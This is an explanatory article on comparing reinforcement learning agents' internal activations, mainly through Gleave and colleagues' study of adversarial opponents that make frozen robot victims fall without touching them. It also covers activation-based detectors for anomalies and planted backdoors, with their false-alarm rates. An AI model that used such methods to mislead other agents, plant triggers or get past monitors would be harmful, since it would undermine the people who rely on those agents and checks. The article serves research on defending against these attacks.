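# Comparing a reinforcement learning agent's internal activations across opponents and environments

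## What is compared, and what a difference can show

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Such agents play games, steer simulated robots and share tasks with partners. In most of them, a neural network chooses the actions, and its designers specify how it learns but not what it learns. The agent's behaviour often doesn't reveal what it has learned, since an agent that always reaches the exit may have learned to look for exits or merely to walk right. Researchers therefore also record the numbers inside the network, its activations, while the agent meets different opponents, partners or levels, and compare the recordings to work out what the network has learned to represent.

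### Agents, networks and activations

An agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into action probabilities. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The sum has no term for opponents, walls or keys. If a network represents any of these, it does so because that helped it collect reward, or as a by-product of something that did.

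Agents that face an opponent are usually trained through self-play, in which the agent practises against copies of itself, often older ones. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated wrestlers and footballers that had trained in pairs against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Changing the opponent is a natural test for such agents because they have a great deal of experience with one family of opponents but none with an opponent that plays differently from every copy.

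The network is a stack of layers, each a row of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function (a common one replaces negative totals with zero). The result is the unit's activation for that input. The last layer's results become the action probabilities.

Networks that process images or game boards are mostly convolutional. They slide small filters across the whole input, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with one value per location. A channel that responds to doors has high values wherever there is a door.

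Other networks are recurrent, which means they have a memory, a set of activations called the hidden state that they carry from one time step to the next. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cook alongside partners of varying skill. They write the update as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where the new hidden state depends on the old one and on the current observation. Memory matters for comparisons because a recurrent network can be in two different states at the same observation if the history differed, whereas a network without memory produces the same activations whenever the observation is the same, whoever the opponent is. No single view of the kitchen shows how fast a partner works, so a network can hold that information only by building it up over time.

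### Freeze, vary, record, compare

After training, researchers freeze the network's weights so that no difference between two recordings can come from further learning. They then vary the opponent, the partner, the level, a single object in the level, or the network itself, by using copies saved at different stages of training (checkpoints). Mon-Williams and colleagues also froze the partners and drew each partner's working speeds at random at the start of an episode, so they knew exactly how the partners differed.

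Researchers record the activations of one or more layers in a table, with a row for each time step and a column for each unit. Gleave and colleagues joined two layers of 64 units into rows of 128 numbers and collected 20,000 time steps against each opponent. The choice of layer affects the result of comparing these tables, because early layers are close to the observation and differ whenever it does, while late layers are close to the action and tend to differ whenever the agent acts differently.

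The practice goes back about a decade, to maps of agents that played Atari video games. *Policy Distillation* (2015) plotted the activations of one network that played ten games, using t-SNE, a method that reduces long rows of numbers to points on a two-dimensional map and tries to keep similar rows close together. The first layer's activations separated by game, possibly just because the games look different. The last layer's activations also separated by game, but varied more within each game. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) recorded the 512 units of the last hidden layer across 120,000 game states for agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. It mapped the states with t-SNE and coloured the points by features such as the ball's position or the submarine's remaining oxygen. In Breakout, the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the bricks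 formed their own clusters, which the agent left only once the tunnel was complete. Another cluster held states in which an emulator bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. These maps were exploratory: a person examined and named the clusters, and the maps covered one agent at a time. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) noted the difficulty of extending them to several agents and instead mapped the console's memory, which is the same for every agent that plays a given game.

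### Populations, minimal pairs and two versions of one network

Later work compares activations in three main ways, which differ in how much they hold constant. The loosest compares whole populations. The agent plays many episodes against opponent A and many against opponent B, and researchers test whether the two sets of activations differ, for instance with a density model, which estimates how probable a new activation would be among the old ones. Gleave and colleagues used this approach. It covers natural play and does not require researchers to guess beforehand which feature matters. However, a new opponent changes almost everything that follows. The agent stands in different places, falls over more often and plays shorter or longer games, and the comparison mixes all these effects. Neighbouring time steps also resemble each other, so 20,000 recorded time steps provide far fewer independent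 observations. A difference between A and B therefore means little until researchers have checked how much two sets of recordings against A differ from each other, and how much recordings against A differ from those against another ordinary opponent.

A minimal pair removes most of that clutter. It consists of two inputs that are as alike as possible except for one feature, such as two pictures of a level in which only the key has moved. Given fixed weights, any difference in the activations must then come from the key. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of prompting a language model about the capital of France and then the capital of Italy. Comparing the two can show what makes the answer Paris or Rome, but not what makes it a city, because both prompts share that. Minimal pairs for agents have the same limitation. They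 are also hard to construct, because changing one feature often changes others. Moving a key, for example, also changes its distance from the agent and perhaps the shortest route to the exit. For a recurrent agent, the whole history has to match, not only the last picture.

The third approach holds the input fixed and changes the network. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) did this in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, using agents that learned to pick up an object with a robot gripper. They collected three successful episodes and compared the internal activations of fully trained networks with those of networks that still had their random starting weights. In the trained networks, states with similar rewards lay close together. Surprisingly, an untrained network showed much the same structure when it received the camera images as short codes, which a separate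 network had learned to produce beforehand. An untrained network that received the raw images did not. The structure therefore came from the input, and without the untrained network for comparison, it could easily have been attributed to the agent's learning.

Differences between two versions of a network can be hard to interpret. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) compared an intact control network with copies in which they had forced some units to zero. Each copy ran its own episodes. A damaged network acts differently and soon encounters different situations, so differences in its activations reflect both the damage and the new situations. Feeding both networks the same stored observations avoids this problem, but it may still be unclear which activation in one network corresponds to which in the other. Unit 7 of one agent has no particular relation to unit 7 of another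 that began from different random weights. Further training can also shift the pattern that represents a feature within a single network. For that reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, treat features that seem to exist in only one of two versions as hypotheses that need further testing.

### A worked example

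Suppose one layer of a wrestling agent's network has just two units. Researchers record the units' activations while the agent wrestles its usual opponents and then a new one.

| | Mean, usual opponents | Standard deviation | Mean, new opponent | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | (1.0 − 1.0) / 0.1 = 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.1 = 6 |

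Six standard deviations is a very large shift. If unit 2 follows a bell curve against the usual opponents, a value of 0.8 has a probability density about 65 million times lower than a value of 0.2. But the means don't show how each unit's activation varies during play. Unit 2 might stay at 0.8 throughout, or it might spend a quarter of the time at 0.2 and the rest at 1.0, which gives the same mean but would suggest that it responds to some event in the game. Unit 1 could also have changed, for example by now swinging between 0.5 and 1.5 around the same mean as before.

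The shift in unit 2 may mean that the unit encodes the opponent, with high activation against this kind of opponent whatever the two wrestlers are doing. If so, its activation should stay high when researchers look only at moments when the wrestlers' positions match positions from ordinary games. This interpretation is limited for a network without memory, which can distinguish two opponents only by what the current observation contains.

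The unit may instead reflect the agent's changed situation. Perhaps the new opponent crouches, the agent leans forward to reach it, and unit 2 tracks the agent's own tilt. If so, an ordinary opponent that made the agent lean just as far would also bring the unit to 0.8. This is the explanation to rule out first in population comparisons, because it requires only that different opponents lead to different games.

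Another possibility is that the network is outside its normal range. Unit 2 almost never reached 0.8 in ordinary play, so training had little chance to shape how the later layers respond to such a value, and the value may not represent anything in particular. If so, other strange opponents quite unlike this one should also disturb the unit. Being off-distribution, that is, unlike anything in training or normal play, is not enough to make an agent lose. Among the wrestlers and footballers, an opponent that moved at random pushed the agents' activations almost as far from normal as opponents trained specifically to beat them. Yet Gleave and colleagues found that random opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time in the sumo games and in a game where one robot must run past another, although random or motionless opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time in a penalty shoot-out.

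The three readings can also be true together, and the two rows of the table cannot separate them.

Suppose the layer feeds a single decision, whether to step forward, through the score z = a₁ + w·a₂ − 1, where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations and w is the outgoing weight of unit 2. The probability of stepping forward is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With w = 5, the mean activations give z = 1 against the usual opponents and z = 4 against the new one, so the probability rises from 73 to 98 per cent. With w = 0, z is 0 in both cases and the probability stays at 50 per cent. The recorded activations are identical in the two networks, including the shift of six standard deviations, but the shift affects the agent's decision only in the network with w = 5.

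Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, but units with little effect on the choice of action are not unusual. Many agents have a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and is used only to guide training. In the gripper agents of McInroe and colleagues, the critic and the policy share most of their network, so a unit in the shared part could affect the critic's estimate but hardly affect the choice of action.

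Changes in different units can also cancel out. If two units have outgoing weights of 1 and −1 and both rise by 0.6, the next layer receives the same total as before. In general, if W is the matrix of outgoing weights, h is the layer's activations and v is a change in them, the next layer receives W(h + v) = Wh whenever Wv = 0. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such a direction causally disconnected. There are many of these directions wherever a wide layer feeds a narrow one. If 64 units feed seven action scores and nothing else, the activations can vary along at least 57 independent directions without changing any score.

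### Differing, encoding and using

It follows that "the network responds to the opponent" can mean three things, and each of them needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the activations differ between two conditions. This holds when recordings from the two conditions are further apart than two recordings from the same condition. Such a difference can be useful as a warning, since it may show that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation before anyone knows why.

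Saying that the activations encode a feature is a stronger claim, because it requires that the feature can be read from them across many cases in which other things vary. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple linear model trained to predict the feature from activations and then tested on new cases. A probe on unit 2 would have to predict the opponent correctly whether the agent leans forward or stands upright. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about what matters. Barez and colleagues add that a layer may carry information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. The gripper network with random weights shows that a network can encode a feature without any learning.

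To say that an agent uses information in its activations is to claim that changing them, while keeping the observation the same, would change how the agent acts. Only an intervention can test this. The least precise intervention is to switch units off. When Meyes and colleagues silenced 30 per cent of the first layer in a network that balances a pole on a cart, performance did not suffer. In two related tasks, where the agent first had to swing a pole or pendulum upright, doing this usually lowered the agent's score but sometimes raised it. More precise interventions include activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another, and steering vectors, which add the difference between two sets of activations to a later run.

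The results of interventions can also mislead. If silencing a unit doesn't change behaviour, the agent may still have been using the information that unit carried, because other units can carry a copy of it. If changing activations does alter behaviour, the change may have pushed the network into a state that never arises in play. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of how the behaviour comes about.

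Showing that the agent uses the unit does not show what the unit encodes, either. Suppose researchers set unit 2 to 0.8 by hand in the network with w = 5, during a match against an ordinary opponent. The probability of stepping forward rises from 73 to 98 per cent, so the agent uses the unit. But it might be using the unit as a measure of its own tilt. To claim that the agent uses a representation of its opponent, researchers have to show that the activations change with the opponent when the situation is held fixed, and that changing those activations changes what the agent does.

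## Humanoid robots facing opponents that confuse them

Gleave and colleagues recorded their agents' activations to explain some strange defeats. In one game, a robot that was supposed to block a runner collapsed on the floor instead, and the runner fell over too, although nothing had touched it. The runner's recorded activations were far from normal. The researchers got better evidence about why it fell from a cruder test, in which they hid the opponent from the runner.

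### The games and the attack

Researchers at OpenAI had created the games and released trained agents for them. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers compete in a round arena, and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest with four-legged bodies. Each robot observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The runner's network has no memory, while the kickers and wrestlers have recurrent networks.

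The researchers took one trained agent, the victim, froze its weights and trained a new opponent, the adversary, to beat it. With the victim frozen, this becomes an ordinary learning problem for a single agent. Let T(s, a, b) be the probabilities of the next state when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b in state s. The victim draws b from a fixed policy, so the adversary can treat the victim as part of its environment, with the probabilities

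T′(s, a) = average of T(s, a, b) over the victim's actions b in state s.

The adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It had no access to the victim's weights or activations, and it trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the normal blocker. In Kick and Defend, an adversarial goalkeeper beat one of the kickers in 93 per cent of games, while a normal goalkeeper beat it in 80 per cent, according to slides by Gleave and colleagues. Neither adversary ever stands up, and neither touches its victim, as Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*.

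In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary couldn't win by collapsing and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. The first of three victims fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than normal opponents won.

### How probable are the victim's activations?

The 128 recorded activations come from the feed-forward layers of the victim's network. For the kickers and wrestlers, they don't include the hidden state, which would hold any memory of the opponent's earlier behaviour.

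Gleave and colleagues began by fitting a density model to activations from games against one normal opponent. They used a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A single cloud would describe a robot's activations badly if standing, running and falling each produced a separate cluster. For a row of activations h, the density is

p(h) = Σₖ αₖ N(h; μₖ, Cₖ), with k running from 1 to 20.

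Here αₖ is the share of the data that belongs to cloud k, and μₖ is the cloud's centre. The covariance matrix Cₖ describes how much each unit varies and which units rise and fall together. The density of one cloud is

N(h; μ, C) = (2π)⁻⁶⁴ |C|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ)).

The product (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ) is the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. A shift of six standard deviations from the centre of a single cloud, like that of unit 2 in the earlier example, therefore lowers the log density by 6² / 2 = 18.

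The researchers then kept the mixture fixed and calculated the average log-likelihood of the activations for each opponent:

L = (1/n) Σₜ log p(hₜ), where n is the number of time steps.

A lower L means that the victim's activations are less like those in games against the first opponent.

The researchers also held out some recordings against that first opponent for validation, because the mixture has many parameters. Each cloud has 128 numbers for its centre and 8,256 for its covariance, so 20 clouds have about 168,000. If the clouds shared 20,000 time steps equally, each would be fitted to only 1,000, many of them nearly identical to the steps around them. Such a model can overfit and then assign a low probability to any new recording, even one against the same opponent. The held-out recordings measure this effect. They were also used, along with a criterion that penalises extra parameters,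 to choose 20 clouds after trying between 5 and 80.

The adversary produced the least probable activations, but an opponent that moved at random came close. Normal opponents from separate training runs generally produced activations almost as probable as the held-out ones, but in Sumo Humans the activations were as improbable as those against the random opponent. The mixture for that game modeled the first wrestler's activations against a copy of itself, so even another competent wrestler was evidently a large change. You Shall Not Pass has only one trained pair, so there was no second normal blocker to compare with the adversary.

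The runner's activations depend only on its current observation, so the low likelihoods in You Shall Not Pass may simply reflect that an opponent lying on the floor shows the runner joint positions it would rarely have seen in training. The recordings probably also include moments when the runner was already stumbling, in which case some of the unusual activations would result from the fall rather than cause it. Calculating L only for the time steps before the first stumble would help to separate causes from effects.

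### What the t-SNE map shows

The researchers also drew maps of the activations with t-SNE. This method first converts distances between rows of activations into probabilities of being neighbours. For rows hᵢ and hⱼ, the probability is

p(j | i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where k runs over all rows except i.

The algorithm averages p(j | i) and p(i | j) and divides by the number of rows to get one value pᵢⱼ for each pair. The points yᵢ and yⱼ on the map also have a neighbour probability, qᵢⱼ, which is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). The algorithm moves the points to minimise Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), which mainly penalises separating close neighbours. The user chooses the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ for each point to match it.

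Gleave and colleagues used 5,000 time steps per opponent. In their main map, which is for the second kicker, the points for the adversary, the random opponent and a normal goalkeeper occupy clearly separate regions. The researchers also found that the adversary's points are the most widely scattered, followed by the random opponent's.

The separation is credible because the density model also found a difference between these kinds of opponent. The scatter is much weaker evidence. Suppose two clusters of activations are far apart and identical except that one is ten times as wide. For points in the wider cluster, the algorithm chooses a σᵢ ten times as large, so the factor of ten cancels in the formula for p(j | i). Both clusters then get the same neighbour probabilities, and nothing in t-SNE makes it draw one larger than the other. The scatter on a map therefore doesn't measure the scatter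 among the original 128 activations. Adding up the variances of the units would measure that directly.

Gaps between clusters are also unreliable. Once two clusters are well apart, the neighbour probabilities between them are practically zero, so moving them ten times further apart barely changes the calculation. The map also depends on the perplexity, for which the researchers tried eight values between 5 and 1,000. They chose 250 because it gave the clearest picture, with a moderate number of distinct clusters. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it means that the number of clusters on the map isn't independent evidence. Consecutive time steps from a single game can also form their own cluster and look like a distinct type of behaviour. UMAP, a newer method that also works from neighbours, needs similar care.

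### Hiding the opponent from the victim

For the masking test, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's joint positions in the victim's observation with fixed values from a typical starting position. The victim still observed its own body, and neither its weights nor the adversary's changed. The results for You Shall Not Pass were:

| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
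|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner loses more often to a normal blocker when it can't see it. But against the adversary, hiding the opponent raised the runner's win rate from 14 to 99 per cent. The pattern was similar but less clear in the other games.

This test is better evidence about causes than either analysis of the activations, because masking changes only one part of the observation, while switching opponents changes the whole game. The jump to 99 per cent must therefore come from what the runner observes of its opponent. The test also rules out the possibility that the adversary won by physically getting in the way, since a runner that couldn't see it should then have done no better. The density model and the t-SNE map would have looked much the same under either explanation.

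The test provides less evidence about what happens inside the network. It doesn't identify the activations that make the runner fall, and it removes all of the runner's information about its opponent, not only the strange posture. The masked observation is also rather strange, because the blocker appears frozen at the start while the runner goes past. The runner almost always copes with that, which is a further sign that an odd observation alone doesn't make it fall. The study did not include a more direct experiment, which would let the runner see the adversary but replace the activations in one layer with those from a masked run. If the runner then stayed on its feet, that layer would carry the signal that makes it fall.

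A victim may also be easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of what it observes. An adversary controls 24 of the numbers its victim observes in Sumo Humans but only 15 in Sumo Ants, where it wins far less often. Gleave and colleagues expected this because image classifiers also seem easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimensions.

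### Unusual activations without defeat

Random opponents make the victim's activations unusual but rarely win outside the penalty shoot-out. The other opponents' win rates don't follow the order of the likelihoods either:

| Game | Opponent | Victim's activations | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Normal blocker | Reference | 47% |
| | Random | Very improbable | Under 1% |
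| | Adversary | Least probable | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Normal goalkeeper | Close to reference | 80% |
| | Random | Very improbable | 30–50% |
| | Adversary | Least probable | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Another normal wrestler | As improbable as with random | 71% |
| | Random | Very improbable | Under 1% |
| | Adversary | Least probable | 62% |

The rows match only roughly. The likelihoods are for the first victim in each game, but in Kick and Defend and in Sumo Humans, the win rates of normal opponents and adversaries are for the second victim. The figures for random opponents also include motionless ones.

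The contrasts are still large enough to matter. In Sumo Humans, a wrestler from another training run causes activations as unusual as those caused by a random opponent, but wins about 70 times as often. In Kick and Defend, the normal goalkeeper wins more often than the random one, even though it causes more ordinary activations in the kicker.

A likelihood measures how far activations have moved from their usual range, but the effect on behaviour depends on the direction they moved. The adversary's training was a search for postures that move the activations in a harmful direction, which an opponent flailing at random will seldom find. Unusual activations may still contribute to the runner's falls, but the falls must also have a more specific cause.

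### Retraining the victim

The researchers also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Gleave describes a better version, which trained for 20 million time steps with half of the episodes against a normal opponent. The normal blocker then won 57 per cent of games, up from 48 per cent before retraining.

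But when the researchers attacked a retrained runner with the same method, the new adversary won 88 per cent of games against it and 76 per cent against the original runner, according to the slides by Gleave and colleagues. This adversary lies on the ground and trips the runner. Retraining therefore seems to have protected the runner from being confused at a distance, but not from being tripped.

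The study does not analyze the retrained runner's activations, though doing so would have been a useful check. If the old adversary still produced activations far from those in normal games while the runner stayed upright, that distance alone could not explain the original falls.

### Activation density as an alarm

A measure that doesn't explain a defeat might still give warning of one. The same slides list detection through density models as future work, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector of this kind for agents that play Atari games. They reduced the 512 activations of the last hidden layer to 50 dimensions and fitted one Gaussian cloud for each action c. The score of a new observation with reduced activations f is its squared distance from the nearest cloud:

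M = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ C_c⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

M is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which also appears in the Gaussian mixture. If the activations were Gaussian, M would exceed about 67.5 for 5 per cent of ordinary observations, so the researchers set the alarm threshold there.

Half of the test observations were abnormal, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. In Breakout, the detector reached 88 per cent on images with tiny changes meant to mislead the agent, but only 50 per cent on frames from a different game, Asterix. A second version, fitted to the most compact part of the data so that stray points had less influence, reached 91 per cent on both. The activations evidently did differ when the agent saw the wrong game, but the first detector missed the difference. Even the second version reached only 46.4 per cent when an agent trained on Asterix saw frames from Space Invaders.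 Accuracy on this test equals (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2, so the false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points above the detection rate, and therefore at least 7 per cent instead of the intended 5.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 monitors robot arms, often with policies that learned from demonstrations rather than reward. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tested two monitors in simulation. The first caught 99 per cent of failures and gave false alarms in 3 per cent of successful attempts, while the second caught 95 per cent and gave false alarms in 6 per cent. Half of the first monitor's alarms came more than 10 time steps after the failure had begun, and half of the second's came more than 25 steps after, which may be too late to prevent the failure. On a real robot, there were only eight successful attempts, one of which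 set off a false alarm (13 per cent). The chance that a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.

Another detector uses a robot policy's activations to estimate how far the robot has got with its task, on the assumption that progress stalls in unfamiliar situations. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), the detector had about a 0.80 chance of scoring an unfamiliar moment above a familiar one on one group of tasks, and about a 0.83 chance on another. The competing detectors had not trained on the second group of tasks, and they did worse there.

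Mahalanobis distance can help show when a robot is failing, but it may not show which of two policies performs better. In a rice-scooping task in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), the weakest policy's distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon left the bowl and the robot got stuck. Two stronger policies had similar distances even though one performed better. *ActProbe* (2026) partly explains such limits by noting that a robot policy's internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a detector that works on one task may not transfer to the next. Comparisons between opponents have much the same problem, because a new opponent also changes the scene.

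Unfamiliar situations that the agent can handle can cause false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore combines a novelty score for the policy's internal features with a measure of how uncertain its actions are. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), an alarm only hands control to a slower planner, and the default threshold is the median score from ordinary play, so about half of all ordinary states trigger an alarm.

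Timing can also distort these rates, because an agent's scores may drift during a normal episode. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) controls for this by comparing scores after a disturbance with scores at the same time steps in undisturbed episodes. Its eight detectors use observations and transitions between states instead of activations. Several easily detected corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in how the environment responded to actions were difficult to detect. A density model of single states is poorly suited to detecting such changes in response, since every state can look normal while the sequence is wrong. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahalanobis distance did worse in all four test environments than a detector based on the errors of a forward model,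 which predicts what should happen next.

Detectors for hostile behaviour come closer to the original problem. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) flags members of robot groups when their actions are improbable. Its method caught 88 per cent of one aggressive type, and 96 per cent after the researchers excluded hostile robots that did no harm. Other detectors look for backdoors, behaviours that an attacker plants during training and can later trigger. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* that a trigger changed the activations of an agent playing Breakout even when the trigger blended into the image.

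*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor detector on You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Humans, where a sequence of moves by the opponent triggers the backdoor. The detector scores the agent's action probabilities, not its hidden activations, and flags any time step that scores above the 95th percentile from clean games. Because about 5 per cent of ordinary time steps also exceed this threshold, the system waits for five flagged steps in a row, then replaces the agent's action with a reference action half the time. In You Shall Not Pass, this raised the win rate of agents under attack from 18 to 48 per cent, about the same as without an attack.

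Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may need recalibrating for new opponents. A detector based on activations would probably have the same weakness in Sumo Humans. In that game, the victim's activations looked as improbable against a non-adversarial opponent from another training run as they did against a random opponent.

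## A cooking agent with partners of different skill

The detectors described above measure only how unusual an agent's activations are. Mon-Williams and colleagues instead tested whether a cooking agent's activations represent how fast its partner works. A linear probe could predict the partner's speed from the agent's hidden state, and it did best for agents that had trained with many partners and could decide which task the partner worked on. The researchers did not alter the hidden state, so the experiment does not show whether the agent uses this information when it acts.

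### The kitchen and the partners

The game is Overcooked-AI, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn reward for every soup they deliver. The study used five layouts, none larger than five by five tiles. The two subtasks are putting ingredients into a pot and serving, which means fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering the soup. The partner has a separate frozen network for each subtask, and two numbers, v₁ and v₂, set how many time steps pass between its actions on each. For example, a partner with v = (1, 9) is quick with ingredients and slow at serving.

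During training, the researchers drew v₁ and v₂ independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. They used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 for testing. The two sets share 2 and 3, so four of the 25 possible test partners could also have appeared in training.

The agent never observes v₁ or v₂, but it has an extra action that sets the partner's current subtask, so it should deliver more soup if it can work out what the partner is good at. The agent's own delay between actions is always 2. Faster agents tended to settle on a policy that didn't depend on the partner, while slower ones struggled to learn an effective policy.

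The agent's network is a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network, with 128 hidden units. At each time step it computes a proposed new state h̃ₜ from the observation and the old state. It also computes a gate zₜ between 0 and 1 for each unit, and mixes old and new:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ.

A unit whose gate stays near 0 keeps its value for many time steps, which would let the network store an estimate of the partner's speed. The agent earned reward for soups and, early in training, for intermediate steps such as putting onions in the pot, but not for predicting its partner.

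With unfamiliar partners, the trained agent delivered more soup than either an agent without memory or a recurrent agent trained with a single partner. Its partners also tended to spend more time on the task they were faster at. The agent's behaviour therefore adapts to the partner.

### Reading speed from the hidden state

The researchers recorded hidden states while the agent cooked with 46 partners in each of the five layouts, from 20 random starting states per partner. That makes 4,600 episodes for each way of training the agent. The test speeds allow only 25 combinations, so at least 21 of the 46 partners must have had other speeds, possibly from training.

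For a first look, they averaged the hidden states over the last 50 time steps of each episode and mapped the results in two dimensions with UMAP. Like t-SNE, this method tries to keep neighbours together. For two rows of activations i and j at a distance dᵢⱼ, it calculates the weight

vᵢⱼ = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance from row i to its nearest neighbour. The user chooses a number of neighbours k, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the weights from row i to its k nearest neighbours add up to log₂ k. It then merges the two directions into wᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ + vⱼᵢ − vᵢⱼvⱼᵢ. The closeness of two points on the map is qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where a and b are constants, and the algorithm moves the points to minimise

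Σ [wᵢⱼ log(wᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log((1 − wᵢⱼ) / (1 − qᵢⱼ))].

The first term penalises separating neighbours, and the second penalises placing unrelated rows close together. As with t-SNE, the width of a cluster on the map means little, because σᵢ rescales the distances around each row. Mon-Williams and colleagues chose settings that show the large-scale layout instead of small clusters, and coloured each point by the difference between the partner's two speeds. The colours were well ordered for agents trained with diverse partners, less so for agents trained with one partner, and least for agents without influence over the partner.

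How ordered a map looks is a matter of judgement, so the linear probes are the more useful evidence. Their input is the average hidden state up to time t:

x̄ₜ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ) / t.

For each possible speed c, the probe has 128 weights w_c and a constant b_c, and it calculates

P(speed = c) = exp(w_c · x̄ₜ + b_c) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · x̄ₜ + bₖ), where k runs over all possible speeds.

The researchers trained separate probes for each subtask, each layout and several values of t. They used 16 of the 20 episodes with each partner for training and 4 for testing. The score is a "distance-aware" accuracy, which presumably gives some credit for near misses. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on random numbers from a normal distribution, paired with the true speeds.

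### Diverse partners, one partner, no influence

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than the baseline, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Accuracy then rose for all three kinds of agent. It rose most for agents that had trained with diverse partners and could assign those partners' subtasks. It rose least for agents that had trained with equally diverse partners but couldn't assign their subtasks, even less than for agents that had trained with only one partner.

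Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents come to represent a partner's abilities when they can influence what the partner does. This is plausible, because an agent gains less from knowing that its partner is slow at serving if it can't give the partner something else to do. But the agents without influence also saw different evidence. The researchers switched these agents' partners from one subtask to the other halfway through, so that the agents would see both. Before the switch, the agents had not seen how fast their partners were at the second subtask. Running the same recorded episodes through all three networks would remove this difference.

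The agent with influence must also represent its next assignment somewhere, since its actions depend on the hidden state. If it usually gives partners the task they are faster at, a probe can partly predict a partner's speeds from the assignment. The probe's success would still mean the agent had responded to the partner, but the hidden state might contain only the assignment and no estimate of the partner's speeds.

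The single-partner agents are harder to explain, because their partner's speeds never changed during training and they had nothing to gain from tracking those speeds. If a probe can still read the speeds from their hidden states, some of that information probably gets there without the agents having learned to represent partners.

The researchers also analyzed only one network per condition and layout. They trained five from different random starting weights and kept the one with the highest return. That is reasonable for comparing good policies, but it doesn't show how much probe accuracy varies between training runs.

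### Changing the partner and hiding the kitchen

In a second experiment, the partner could change in the middle of an episode. During training this happened in half of the episodes, at a random point 30 to 70 per cent of the way through. In the test it always happened at step 300 of 600, when a partner that was slow with ingredients and fast at serving replaced one with the opposite strengths. In all three layouts tested, soup production rose again after the change. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients and the second to serving. On a UMAP map, the average hidden state also moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner to that of the second.

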